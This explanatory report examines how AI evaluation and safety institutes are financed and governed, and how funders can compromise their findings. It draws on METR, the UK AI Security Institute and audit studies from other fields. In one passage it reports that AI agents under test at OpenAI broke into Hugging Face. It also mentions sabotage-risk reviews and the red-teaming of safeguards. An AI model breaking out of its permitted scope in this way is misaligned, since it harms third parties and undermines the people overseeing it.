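# How Shared AI Evaluation and Safety Institutes Are Financed, Governed and Kept Independent

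## What a shared AI evaluation institute does and what it costs

A shared AI evaluation institute tests advanced AI models, or studies their safety, for more than one user and with money from more than one funder. Its users may include governments, companies that develop or buy the models, insurers and the general public. Few existing bodies fit that description fully. The best known rely on one government, one developer or a group of donors. The United Kingdom founded its AI Security Institute in November 2023, and ten other countries have since set up similar organisations, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

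### What evaluators do

An institute's most familiar work is the capability test, in which an evaluator sets a model tasks and records which ones it completes. Much of the effort comes before the test. Evaluators first describe how a harm might come about, then turn that description into a question a test can answer, and only then write the tasks and scoring rules (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025, *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*). They must also draw out the model's best performance through careful prompting and software that lets it use tools and work in steps. In one comparison of cyber skills, the AI Security Institute found that two recent models with openly downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the leading closed models from four to seven months earlier.

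Evaluators also attack a model's safeguards through red-teaming, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* defines as deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave to expose flaws. The access they need depends on how the developer will release the model. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that if users will be able to retrain the model on their own machines, evaluators need the same ability, because a malicious user could remove the safeguards that way.

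A third kind of work is reviewing the risk reports in which developers argue that a model is safe enough to use or release. For an outside evaluator, this involves more reading than testing. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in one such report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very low catastrophic risk from the automation of research. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit, reviewed the report with access to some non-public material and concluded that it did not adequately support this claim (METR, 2026). METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model, and received an unredacted copy for that review (METR, 2026).

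Some evaluators work inside the developer. An embedded evaluator has access close to an employee's and can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to staff. Evaluators can also make shorter visits. After AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six unpaid days on OpenAI's premises analysing roughly 1,300 transcripts, according to MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). An inquiry can also cover several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored those models.

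One body can do all this for many users because much of the cost does not grow with their number. An evaluator can often design a test once and run it on every developer's models, which also makes the results comparable. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing framework. Developers also have reason to prefer showing unreleased models to one well-guarded body rather than to twenty. But Thurnherr and colleagues warn that a public institute could become a single point of failure if its government cuts spending, and they favour having more evaluators with diverse funding. Evaluators can share a test suite or a secure building without joining one organisation, so sharing costs is partly compatible with keeping many evaluators.

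### Kinds of institute

The British institute is a government body, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department says in its annual report for 2025 to 2026 that the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models since it was founded. METR is a non-profit evaluator funded by donations, and it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Commercial evaluators sell evaluation as a service. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will lead the work inside Anthropic, which will pay for it directly.

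A standards body writes the rules for evaluations and may leave the testing to others. The nearest example is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. He described it as a think tank that would work on audit standards but not conduct audits, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). A grant-making fund only gives money to others. Britain's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, which supports new assurance technology, is a small public example.

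In practice, organisations move between these categories. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) records that by August 2026 Brundage was answering questions about AVERI's unpaid work on an audit of Google DeepMind. The research group Epoch AI lists model evaluations for the developer xAI and a software benchmark for METR among its paid projects of 2025. A list of who pays an organisation is therefore a better guide to its conflicts of interest than its label.

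### What the money buys

Staff are the hardest cost to cut. People who can evaluate an advanced model can usually also build one, and Kahn reports that developers often lure qualified auditors away with lucrative offers. METR offers base salaries competitive with those of top AI companies, according to METR's *Careers*. The British institute cannot match those salaries. In 2024 it had to ask the civil service regulator for help recruiting people whom the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) calls "some of the most heavily recruited individuals in their fields". Its pay packages for technical staff combine an ordinary civil service salary with a "technical talent allowance" that makes up roughly half the total. The salary ranges below come from job advertisements by METR (2026), METR's *Platform Engineer, Application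 Security* and a recruitment notice by the AI Security Institute.

| Employer | Post | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Member of technical staff | $285,548–$503,116 |
| METR | Cloud infrastructure engineer | $285,548–$428,581 |
| METR | Application security engineer | $328,000–$579,000 |
| AI Security Institute | Technical staff, level 4 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| AI Security Institute | Technical staff, level 5 | £105,000–£115,000 |
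| AI Security Institute | Technical staff, level 6 | £125,000–£135,000 |

The next cost is computing. An evaluator pays for the machines that run the tests and for the model's output, which developers normally sell by volume. The infrastructure engineer in the table would manage cloud services, outside suppliers of graphics processors and model output, and many thousands of isolated software environments running at once. The annual bill is the number of models multiplied by the tasks per model, the attempts per task and the cost per attempt. An institute that tested 20 models a year on 500 tasks, with 10 attempts at each, would make 100,000 attempts. These would cost $5 million at $50 an attempt, or $35 million at $350. The cost per attempt tends to rise as models take on longer tasks, because each attempt then uses more output.

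Tests also have to be replaced as models improve. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. According to METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, the current version is close to saturation, meaning that the best models have nearly outgrown the tasks, and staff are building a successor. METR also acknowledges in the advertisement that it does not yet run evaluations with the scale, reliability and speed that a formal role in regulation would demand. A budget based on what evaluators do today would probably be too small for that role.

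An evaluator needs secure premises and computer systems because it holds things worth stealing. In early May 2026, attackers probed METR's public systems, used AI agents to look for weaknesses and tried to phish its staff. They seemed to want money, and METR (2026) thinks they may have been after access to advanced models. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a database query tool. Some biological and nuclear work also involves classified information, which requires vetted staff as well as guarded rooms. The AI Security Institute tells applicants that the highest British security clearance usually requires at least ten years of residence in the country, so an institute cannot fill those posts quickly just by spending more.

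Institutes often pay nothing for access to models, but without it they have little to test. The British institute has no legal power to demand models and relies on voluntary agreements. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In October the British AI minister confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). An institute still pays salaries and rent while it waits for access.

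Access requires legal work because each developer wants terms on confidentiality, what the evaluator may publish and how either side can leave. METR negotiated such terms with four companies for its early 2026 pilot. Thurnherr and colleagues worry that small evaluators, unsure of their liability, could feel pressured to sign exploitative contracts. They suggest that public institutes might take on the liability for a time.

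Published totals are scarce. AVERI sought $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years, and had raised $7.5 million of it at its launch. The full budget comes to about $464,000 per person per year, and AVERI planned no testing at the time. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest far more in evaluation capacity, at least $1 billion over five years, or an average of at least $200 million a year. The British government added £120 million for its institute in its October 2026 budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

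### The vocabulary of funding

An institute can spend cash on whatever it needs. Contributions in kind are other things of value, such as computing time, model credits (prepaid use of a developer's models) or seconded staff. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab combines £100 million of public money with £200 million in credits from AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. Adding these together as £300 million would be misleading, because the lab can't pay salaries with credits.

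An institute may spend restricted funding only on a purpose the funder has named, such as tests for biological risk, but it can choose how to spend unrestricted funding. One-off funding arrives once, while recurring funding arrives every year under a rule or a long agreement. AVERI's $13 million, for example, was to cover salaries for two years from a single round of fundraising, after which the institute would have to raise money again.

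Capital costs cover things that last for years, such as a building or a cluster of processors. Running costs cover continuing expenses such as salaries, electricity and rented computing. The same need can often be met with either kind of spending. An institute that rents $35 million of computing a year has a running cost. If it instead bought a cluster for $105 million and used it for three years, it would spend the same amount per year on average, before electricity and repairs, but would need all $105 million at the start. Funders often like capital gifts because the result is visible, but a donated building doesn't cover salaries and may raise running costs.

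### The example institute and the public-good problem

This example assumes an institute that spends $100 million a year, with $50 million going to staff (including legal work), $35 million to computing and $15 million to premises and security. The number of people it can employ depends largely on pay. If the average salary were about $394,000, the midpoint of METR's range for technical staff, and employment costs added a quarter, the staff budget would support roughly 100 people. At £110,000, the middle of the British range, with the same addition and an assumed exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound, it would support about 270, if that many qualified people would accept the pay.

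This institute is hard to fund because its evaluations are what economists call a public good. Once a sound evaluation is published, anyone can use it without leaving less for others. Suppose ten governments and companies each gain $30 million a year from the institute's work. Their combined gain of $300 million far exceeds the $100 million cost, but no single payer would spend $100 million to gain $30 million. If all ten share the cost equally, each pays $10 million and comes out $20 million ahead. But each has an incentive to drop out, because it would keep the whole $30 million benefit if the other nine carried on, and they would still gain after paying about $11 million each. Up to six can leave before the arrangement fails. Four remaining payers would owe $25 million each, but three would owe more than $33 million each, which exceeds their benefit.

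Evaluations are not purely public goods in practice. An evaluator can give a developer a private report, and Brundage expects insurers, investors and large customers to demand audits before they commit money, which would give developers their own reason to pay. This private demand favours tests that help a developer sell its product or get insurance. It is a weaker source of money for tests of dangers to outsiders, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Thurnherr and colleagues raise the argument that developers should pay most of the cost because they stand to gain most from advanced models, but note that an evaluator that depends on developers' business has a reason to please them. A compulsory charge would address free riding but would not settle who controls the money.

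A funding plan for the example institute therefore has to settle four questions. The first is who pays, in cash and in kind, and what share of the $100 million each payer covers. The second is who can stop paying, and how soon. A funder that provides a tenth of the budget and can leave next month may have more influence over the institute than one that provides half and has signed for ten years. The third is who chooses which models and risks staff examine, and which tests they drop when money runs short. The fourth is who owns the assets, including test sets, software, processors and the lease on a secure building. If a funder owns them, the institute may be unable to continue without that funder even if it finds replacement money.

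## What it means for an evaluator to be financially independent

An evaluator is financially independent when no funder can make it materially richer or poorer because of what it finds. If a donor would stop giving after an unwelcome report, the evaluator has a reason to change its reports, even if it never writes an unwelcome one. Losing a donor to a stock-market crash also leaves the evaluator poorer, but gives it no such reason. How much money counts as material depends on the evaluator. Losing $50,000 would hardly affect the example institute, which spends $100 million a year, but could close a group of three people.

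### Related ideas

Auditors have long separated independence in fact from independence in appearance. Independence in fact is a state of mind in which the evaluator would reach the same conclusion whoever paid, and outsiders can't observe it directly. Independence in appearance depends on what an informed outsider would believe. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which uses a test of this kind. Staff write down the details of a possible conflict and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less after reading them.

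Operational independence means that the evaluator decides what to examine, whom to question and when the work is finished. Competence is the ability to do the work well. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise separately from independence, but puts financial and operational dependence under one heading. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, says outside assessors can add "methodological independence", which concerns how they test. A contractor paid by the developer could supply that too.

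An evaluator can have financial independence, freedom to investigate, expertise or the appearance of independence without having the others. METR takes no money from AI companies, but at OpenAI it will begin by studying misbehaviour in a single large training run, which is narrower than METR had proposed, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research, another outside assessor at OpenAI, must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A consultancy with one client could have full access to that client's offices and still go bankrupt if the client left. A developer's own safety team may understand a model better than anyone else, but the company pays all its salaries.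 A panel of retired judges with a large endowment wouldn't depend on a developer for money, but probably couldn't design a test of hacking skills. An evaluator with no visible ties to a developer may appear independent but privately hope to work there, which puts its actual independence in doubt.

### How money reaches a finding

A payer can influence an evaluation before testing begins by choosing the evaluator. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that experts have raised this concern about Anthropic and OpenAI, which both select their own reviewers. A developer doesn't need to ask for a lenient report if it can pass over evaluators with a strict record. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes how, before the 2008 financial crash, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate packages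 of loans. If an agency's employee refused to give the top rating, the bank went to a more compliant agency.

Donors can have a similar effect without giving instructions. The forum post *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* predicts that donors who work at Anthropic will give little to organisations whose work implies the company should slow down, because colleagues with similar information and friends tend to favour similar causes. The post acknowledges that Anthropic's employees hold diverse views and that some may fund critics of the company. The mechanism it describes is plausible, but the post does not measure the size of the effect.

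Renewal gives a funder another chance to exert pressure. Under a one-year contract, the evaluator finishes each report while the funder is deciding whether to renew. A developer can exert similar pressure even if it doesn't fund the evaluator, because withdrawing access to its models leaves the evaluator with less to publish and less to show its donors.

A funder can also restrict what its money is spent on. If a funder gave the example institute $40 million for cyber tests only, the institute would have to cover every other risk with the remaining $60 million. Even if every published finding were accurate, the public would learn little about the risks that nobody had paid to examine.

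Owning shares creates conflicts of interest in both directions. An evaluator that owns part of a developer loses money if its report lowers the developer's value. A developer that owns part of an evaluator may have a vote on how the evaluator is managed, or may decide whether to invest in it again.

Promises of future work usually go to individuals. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, reports that a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic by METR involved an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The assessment followed AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations whose checklist asks whether staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. METR could accurately answer no, because being in talks about a job is not working for the developer. The question also misses someone who left the developer last month or has just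 finished consulting for it. Scientific journals commonly look further back. *PNAS*, for example, counts interests from the 48 months before submission.

### Estimating the loss

A simple formula puts a figure on the pressure from renewal:

Expected loss from an adverse finding = annual income × the funder's share × the added chance of non-renewal × years at stake

The added chance is how much more likely a funder is to leave after an adverse report than after a favourable one. If the probability is 70% after an adverse report and 20% after a favourable one, the added chance is 50 percentage points. A funder who is 70% likely to leave in either case makes the evaluator's funding insecure, but adds nothing to the expected loss from an adverse finding.

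The table applies the formula to the example institute, assuming that its annual income equals its $100 million budget.

| Funder of the example institute | Share of income | Added chance of non-renewal | Years at stake | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to decline renewal | 40% | 50 points | 3 | $60 million |
| Pays by a fixed formula | 40% | 2 points | 3 | $2.4 million |
| Small funder, free to leave | 10% | 50 points | 3 | $15 million |
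| Large funder, long contract | 50% | 2 points | 3 | $3 million |

The first two funders provide the same amount, but the expected loss is 25 times larger for the one that can decline to renew. The expected loss is also five times larger for the small funder that is free to leave than for the large one with a long contract. Rules that only cap each funder's share would not account for these differences.

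The formula assumes that nobody replaces the lost money. If other funders made up half the gap after the first year, the $60 million would fall to $40 million. The figure would rise if other funders became worried and left too. The formula also treats the institute as one decision-maker, although the people writing the report may have more at stake personally. For an evaluator earning $394,000, a job offer at double the salary would add about $1.2 million in pay over three years, which wouldn't appear in the institute's accounts.

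Reputation gives an evaluator a reason not to hide a danger for one funder, because it may lose its other funders when the truth comes out. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that the public standing of the company's named experts makes quiet capture harder. Forum AI is describing its own service, however, and reputation has a mixed record as a safeguard in finance. Scholl notes that customers abandoned Arthur Andersen, the accountants of the failed energy company Enron, but that the accountants of the failed crypto exchange FTX faced a fine of just $745,000. He argues that penalties for the rating agencies came about a decade late and never threatened their survival.

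Suppose the example institute would lose $200 million in income if it were caught hiding a finding. The chance of being caught would have to exceed 30% to outweigh an expected loss of $60 million, but only 1.2% to outweigh $2.4 million. Reputation is therefore a much better safeguard when the funder already has little financial influence. The added chance in these estimates is usually a guess, and a large expected loss doesn't prove that anyone gave in to the pressure. The next section therefore turns to experiments on paid auditors.

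### Two published definitions

Two documents from 2026 define independence for AI evaluators, and they differ most on payment. The first, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that also publishes the AEF-1 standard. The letter appeared on 18 September with more than 100 signatories, who want embedded evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. At a minimum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have "other significant commercial business" with them, or pay them anything that depends on their findings.

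The word "other" allows an ordinary fee. Under these minimum conditions, a developer could pay an evaluator $40 million a year, provided the contract did not tie the money to the result. Even then, both sides could know that a harsh report would end the relationship. The signatories address this in a separate condition, which says evaluators should have funding arrangements that make them confident of staying funded after unflattering findings. They accept the funder's share in the formula and try to reduce the added chance of non-renewal, but do not specify how.

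The second definition comes from the policy framework for governments that Anthropic (2026) published in June. It would require an evaluator to have no "financial interest in the developer" and its individual reviewers to have no major conflicts of interest. Evaluators would certify their independence, possibly by disclosing their funding, pay, shares, board seats and employment. Anthropic also suggests waiting periods before evaluators take jobs with developers. To counter what it calls "evaluator shopping", it suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the highly rated ones to developers at random, so that developers would not choose their own. Anthropic also proposes that a government agency could eventually carry out the evaluations itself, which would remove that choice too.

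It is unclear whether a fee counts as a financial interest. The phrase could cover only shares and similar holdings, or it could extend to any contract the evaluator would not want to lose. Anthropic seems to favour the broader reading as a goal, since it recommends government or pooled money so that evaluators can remain "financially independent of any given developer", but in practice it pays Accenture directly. Both definitions come from interested parties. Anthropic is a developer that evaluators would assess, and several signatories of the letter lead organisations that carry out evaluations and could lose income if fees were banned.

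### An unpaid evaluator with friends at the developer

An evaluator can go far in refusing money and still face doubts about its independence, as METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the legal standard for accountants. Gyges notes that an accountant would generally have a conflict of interest after living with or dating the people under audit. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has also questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP.

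Part of the dispute concerns indirect money. METR accepts free model output from developers, an in-kind contribution. Gyges also points to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. The grant-maker's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and Coefficient Giving had funded that programme. Gyges suspects that the parties expected the money to reach METR, but acknowledges having no proof.

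Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays a claim that wealth from Anthropic shares supports METR through foundations linked to Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Protos says it has not checked the claim. Forbes put the holding at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, a stake that could be worth over $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz replied that a foundation holds all the shares and that he does not personally benefit from them.

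METR would lose money through Anthropic's share price only if one of its findings lowered the company's value, the foundation cut its grants in response, and the cut reached METR. If each step had a one-in-ten chance once the previous ones had happened, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. A donor who disliked a finding could cut off funding directly. Moskovitz's reply answers the charge of personal profit but does not rule this out.

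METR's criticism of Anthropic evidently did not end their relationship. In May 2026 METR published both the original and the updated version of its critical *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, with an appendix on the differences between them. Five months later Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal systems. However, a finding that delayed an important product might have a different effect.

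How much independence METR needs also depends on the role others give it. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it was auditing anyone or providing meaningful oversight. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as a possible embedded evaluator and compared the arrangement to supervisors working inside banks. Gyges objects that bank supervisors work for the government, whereas Anthropic can remove METR at any time.

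METR receives no cash from Anthropic, so by that measure it is financially independent. The indirect money leaves some doubt, and several critics clearly do not think METR appears independent. More money from other sources would not change its employees' friendships. It would help more to keep staff with close ties off particular assessments and, as Gyges suggests, to have an accounting firm publicly review METR for conflicts of interest.

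### An evaluator partly owned by a rival

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, presents a different problem because one of its investors competes with OpenAI. In November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire as an outside assessor, alongside Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* confirms that the competitor, Anthropic, had invested in April 2025. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* describes this as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Goodfire had earlier received money from a fund that Menlo leads jointly with Anthropic.

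Goodfire later raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* does not name Anthropic among the investors, but its list ends with "and others". It is unclear whether Anthropic still holds its shares in Goodfire, and Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not establish whether Anthropic has any control over the company.

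A rival might use its shares in an evaluator to influence an assessment, which is probably a bigger concern than the value of the shares. If Anthropic held 1% of Goodfire, a figure assumed here, the stake would be worth $12.5 million at that valuation. Anthropic could gain far more if a damaging report drove OpenAI's customers away. The published rules deal with this risk poorly. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 bars control by the developer under assessment but only requires disclosure of a competitor's shares. Anthropic's framework likewise refers to an interest in "the developer". The Forum's letter rules out ownership by frontier AI companies in general, which would include a rival, but doesn't specify whether a small stake counts as ownership.

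Goodfire may also have reasons to please OpenAI. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A sale at $5 billion would bring Goodfire's shareholders $3.75 billion more than the company's $1.25 billion valuation. If they believed that a harsh report would reduce the chance of such a sale by 10 percentage points, their expected loss would be about $375 million. The reported refusal suggests that price alone did not sway them. Goodfire will publish findings, but the primary audience for its work is OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

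The two main American cardiology associations have a rule that fits this case better. According to Bak-Coleman, they treat a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a competing drug or device. That member may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, an AI evaluator partly owned by a rival of the developer under evaluation could contribute technical analysis and leave the overall judgement of risk to others.

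### Whether only the degree matters

Some ties will remain after any reform, which supports the argument that full independence is unattainable and only its degree matters. Among possible funders, developers want to sell models, donors may hold shares in AI companies, and governments may want a strong domestic industry. The people who can do the work also move between jobs in a small field. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI and worked at a philanthropy before he co-founded Guidelight, one of the groups whose independence Bak-Coleman questions. Excluding everyone with such a history would leave evaluators with too little expertise. On this view, a buyer of evaluations should look for the least conflicted evaluator who is competent and accept the ties that remain.

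Some financial ties are easy to cut, and evaluators should not keep them just because others are unavoidable. An evaluator can refuse pay that depends on its findings, sell its shares in developers, and take staff off an assessment while they discuss a job with the developer being assessed. Under fixed prohibitions, people with a conflict of interest also don't have to judge how serious it is. A reader commenting on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* argues that even honourable people tend to rationalise when the facts are ambiguous, and that society therefore prefers powerful people not to have extreme conflicts of interest. This argument applies strongly to AI evaluators, who often work with ambiguous facts.

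The reply is stronger for ties that are easy to remove, while the argument from degree is more useful for funding, which every evaluator needs. An institute could ban the easily removed ties and set a ceiling on funding ties. If the example institute limited the expected loss from any one funder to 5% of its annual income, or $5 million, a funder providing 40% of its income with three years of funding at stake would pass only if an adverse finding raised the chance of non-renewal by no more than about 4 percentage points. A one-year contract renewable at the funder's discretion would probably not meet that limit.

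## Evidence on whether the payer changes the finding

A funder's power over an evaluator matters only if it changes what the evaluator reports. Researchers in other fields have measured whether it does. The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment that economists ran on industrial pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Studies of credit ratings, drug trials and drug approvals are observational, so other explanations for their results are harder to rule out.

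### Auditors who no longer depended on their clients

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year and sends the readings to the plant and the state regulator. When Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues began the study reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), auditors already needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their certificates for false reports. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

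The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, of which 240 kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers tied the fee to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

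Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at plants in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. The auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without attracting attention.

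Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangements cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the particle readings in the reformed group still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% on the return visits. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (9 in the first year and 15 in the second), and these firms reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement can't be explained by more honest firms joining the experiment.

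Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants with reformed audits was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, or 0.11 to 0.14 lower when a few very high readings in the comparison group are capped. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Honest audits apparently changed behaviour only where they led to a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit.

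The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing the payer, because every plant in the reformed group received the whole package and the sample was too small to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some parts would have worked alone. If a central pool had paid the auditors but plants had still chosen them, lenient auditors would still have won more work. Higher pay without return visits would have given auditors little reason to change how they worked. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence on the bonus, but weaker than the main result because it compares two years rather than randomised groups.

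In terms of the expected-loss formula, random assignment and central payment brought the added chance of non-renewal close to zero, and the return visits made a false report riskier. The study is good evidence for combining these measures, but much weaker evidence for a central fund that leaves developers free to choose their evaluators. It also lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the results might fade if the people making the return visits colluded with the auditors.

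### Bond ratings after the issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Until 1974 Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings. In July of that year it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done since 1970. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. It used Moody's ratings as a benchmark to separate the effect of S&P's switch from changes that affected all bond ratings.

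While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. This lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. The researchers estimated the saving at $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars, which implies a bond issue of about $51 million.

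The rise in S&P's ratings was also limited to bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, according to the journal version, Jiang, Stanford and Xie's *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012). S&P had most to gain from satisfying clients when expected fees were high, and clients had most to gain from a better rating when their bonds' credit quality was low.

S&P's ratings rose, but the higher ratings may also have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers this explanation. An issuer that has a contract with an agency can give it more non-public information, and the article finds that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults than those paid by investors. Both explanations could be partly right. The rise was concentrated among weaker borrowers, which fits pressure from clients, but private information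 may also matter most for borrowers whose finances are in doubt.

Later comparisons suggest that who pays a rating agency does not by itself determine how strict or accurate its ratings are. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P, which issuers pay, gave stricter and more accurate ratings than Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Fitch, also paid by issuers, was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate.

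An investor that already owns a bond has a reason to want it rated highly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises preliminary evidence that people assigning ratings bias them towards what their investor clients would prefer. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating. An AI evaluator might face a similar problem if insurers paid it, because an insurer that had already covered a developer could prefer a reassuring report.

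The dispute over bond ratings raises the possibility that when an AI developer pays its evaluator, the evaluator gets more information as well as a reason to favour the developer. But developers can give an evaluator access without paying it. METR received the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report and took no money from the company. An institute can therefore refuse a fee and still ask for the information that a paying client would provide.

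### How sponsors shape drug and device studies

Evidence from medicine covers many more studies, but the comparisons are less tidy. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a Cochrane review, a type of systematic review that doctors widely use to judge evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor, according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*.

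Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies were more likely than studies with other sponsors to report favourable findings on whether a treatment works, with a risk ratio of 1.27. If 50 out of 100 studies with other sponsors favoured the treatment, about 64 out of 100 industry-sponsored studies would. The conclusions of industry-sponsored studies also matched their results less often, with a risk ratio of 0.83. If conclusions matched results in 90 out of 100 other studies, they would match in about 75 out of 100 industry-sponsored ones. This second ratio comes from only six papers, and its confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 0.98, so the true difference could be very small.

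The review compares different studies with different sponsors, whereas Jiang and colleagues compared two ratings of the same bond. Companies may get better results partly because they sponsor trials of products they already expect to work. The size of the bias is also uncertain. Nineteen of the papers examined the size of treatment effects, but the reviewers could not combine them because the papers reported their data differently and the results varied, according to Global Family Doctor. Some of the companies also ran the studies themselves, which is more like a developer testing its own models than an outside evaluator working for a fee.

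Lundh and colleagues concluded that the usual checks for methodological flaws could not account for the difference. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017), a statement from one reviewer's university, suggests that the difference could arise because a sponsor can influence how researchers frame a study's question and design the study. For instance, a company might compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival product and then report the result accurately.

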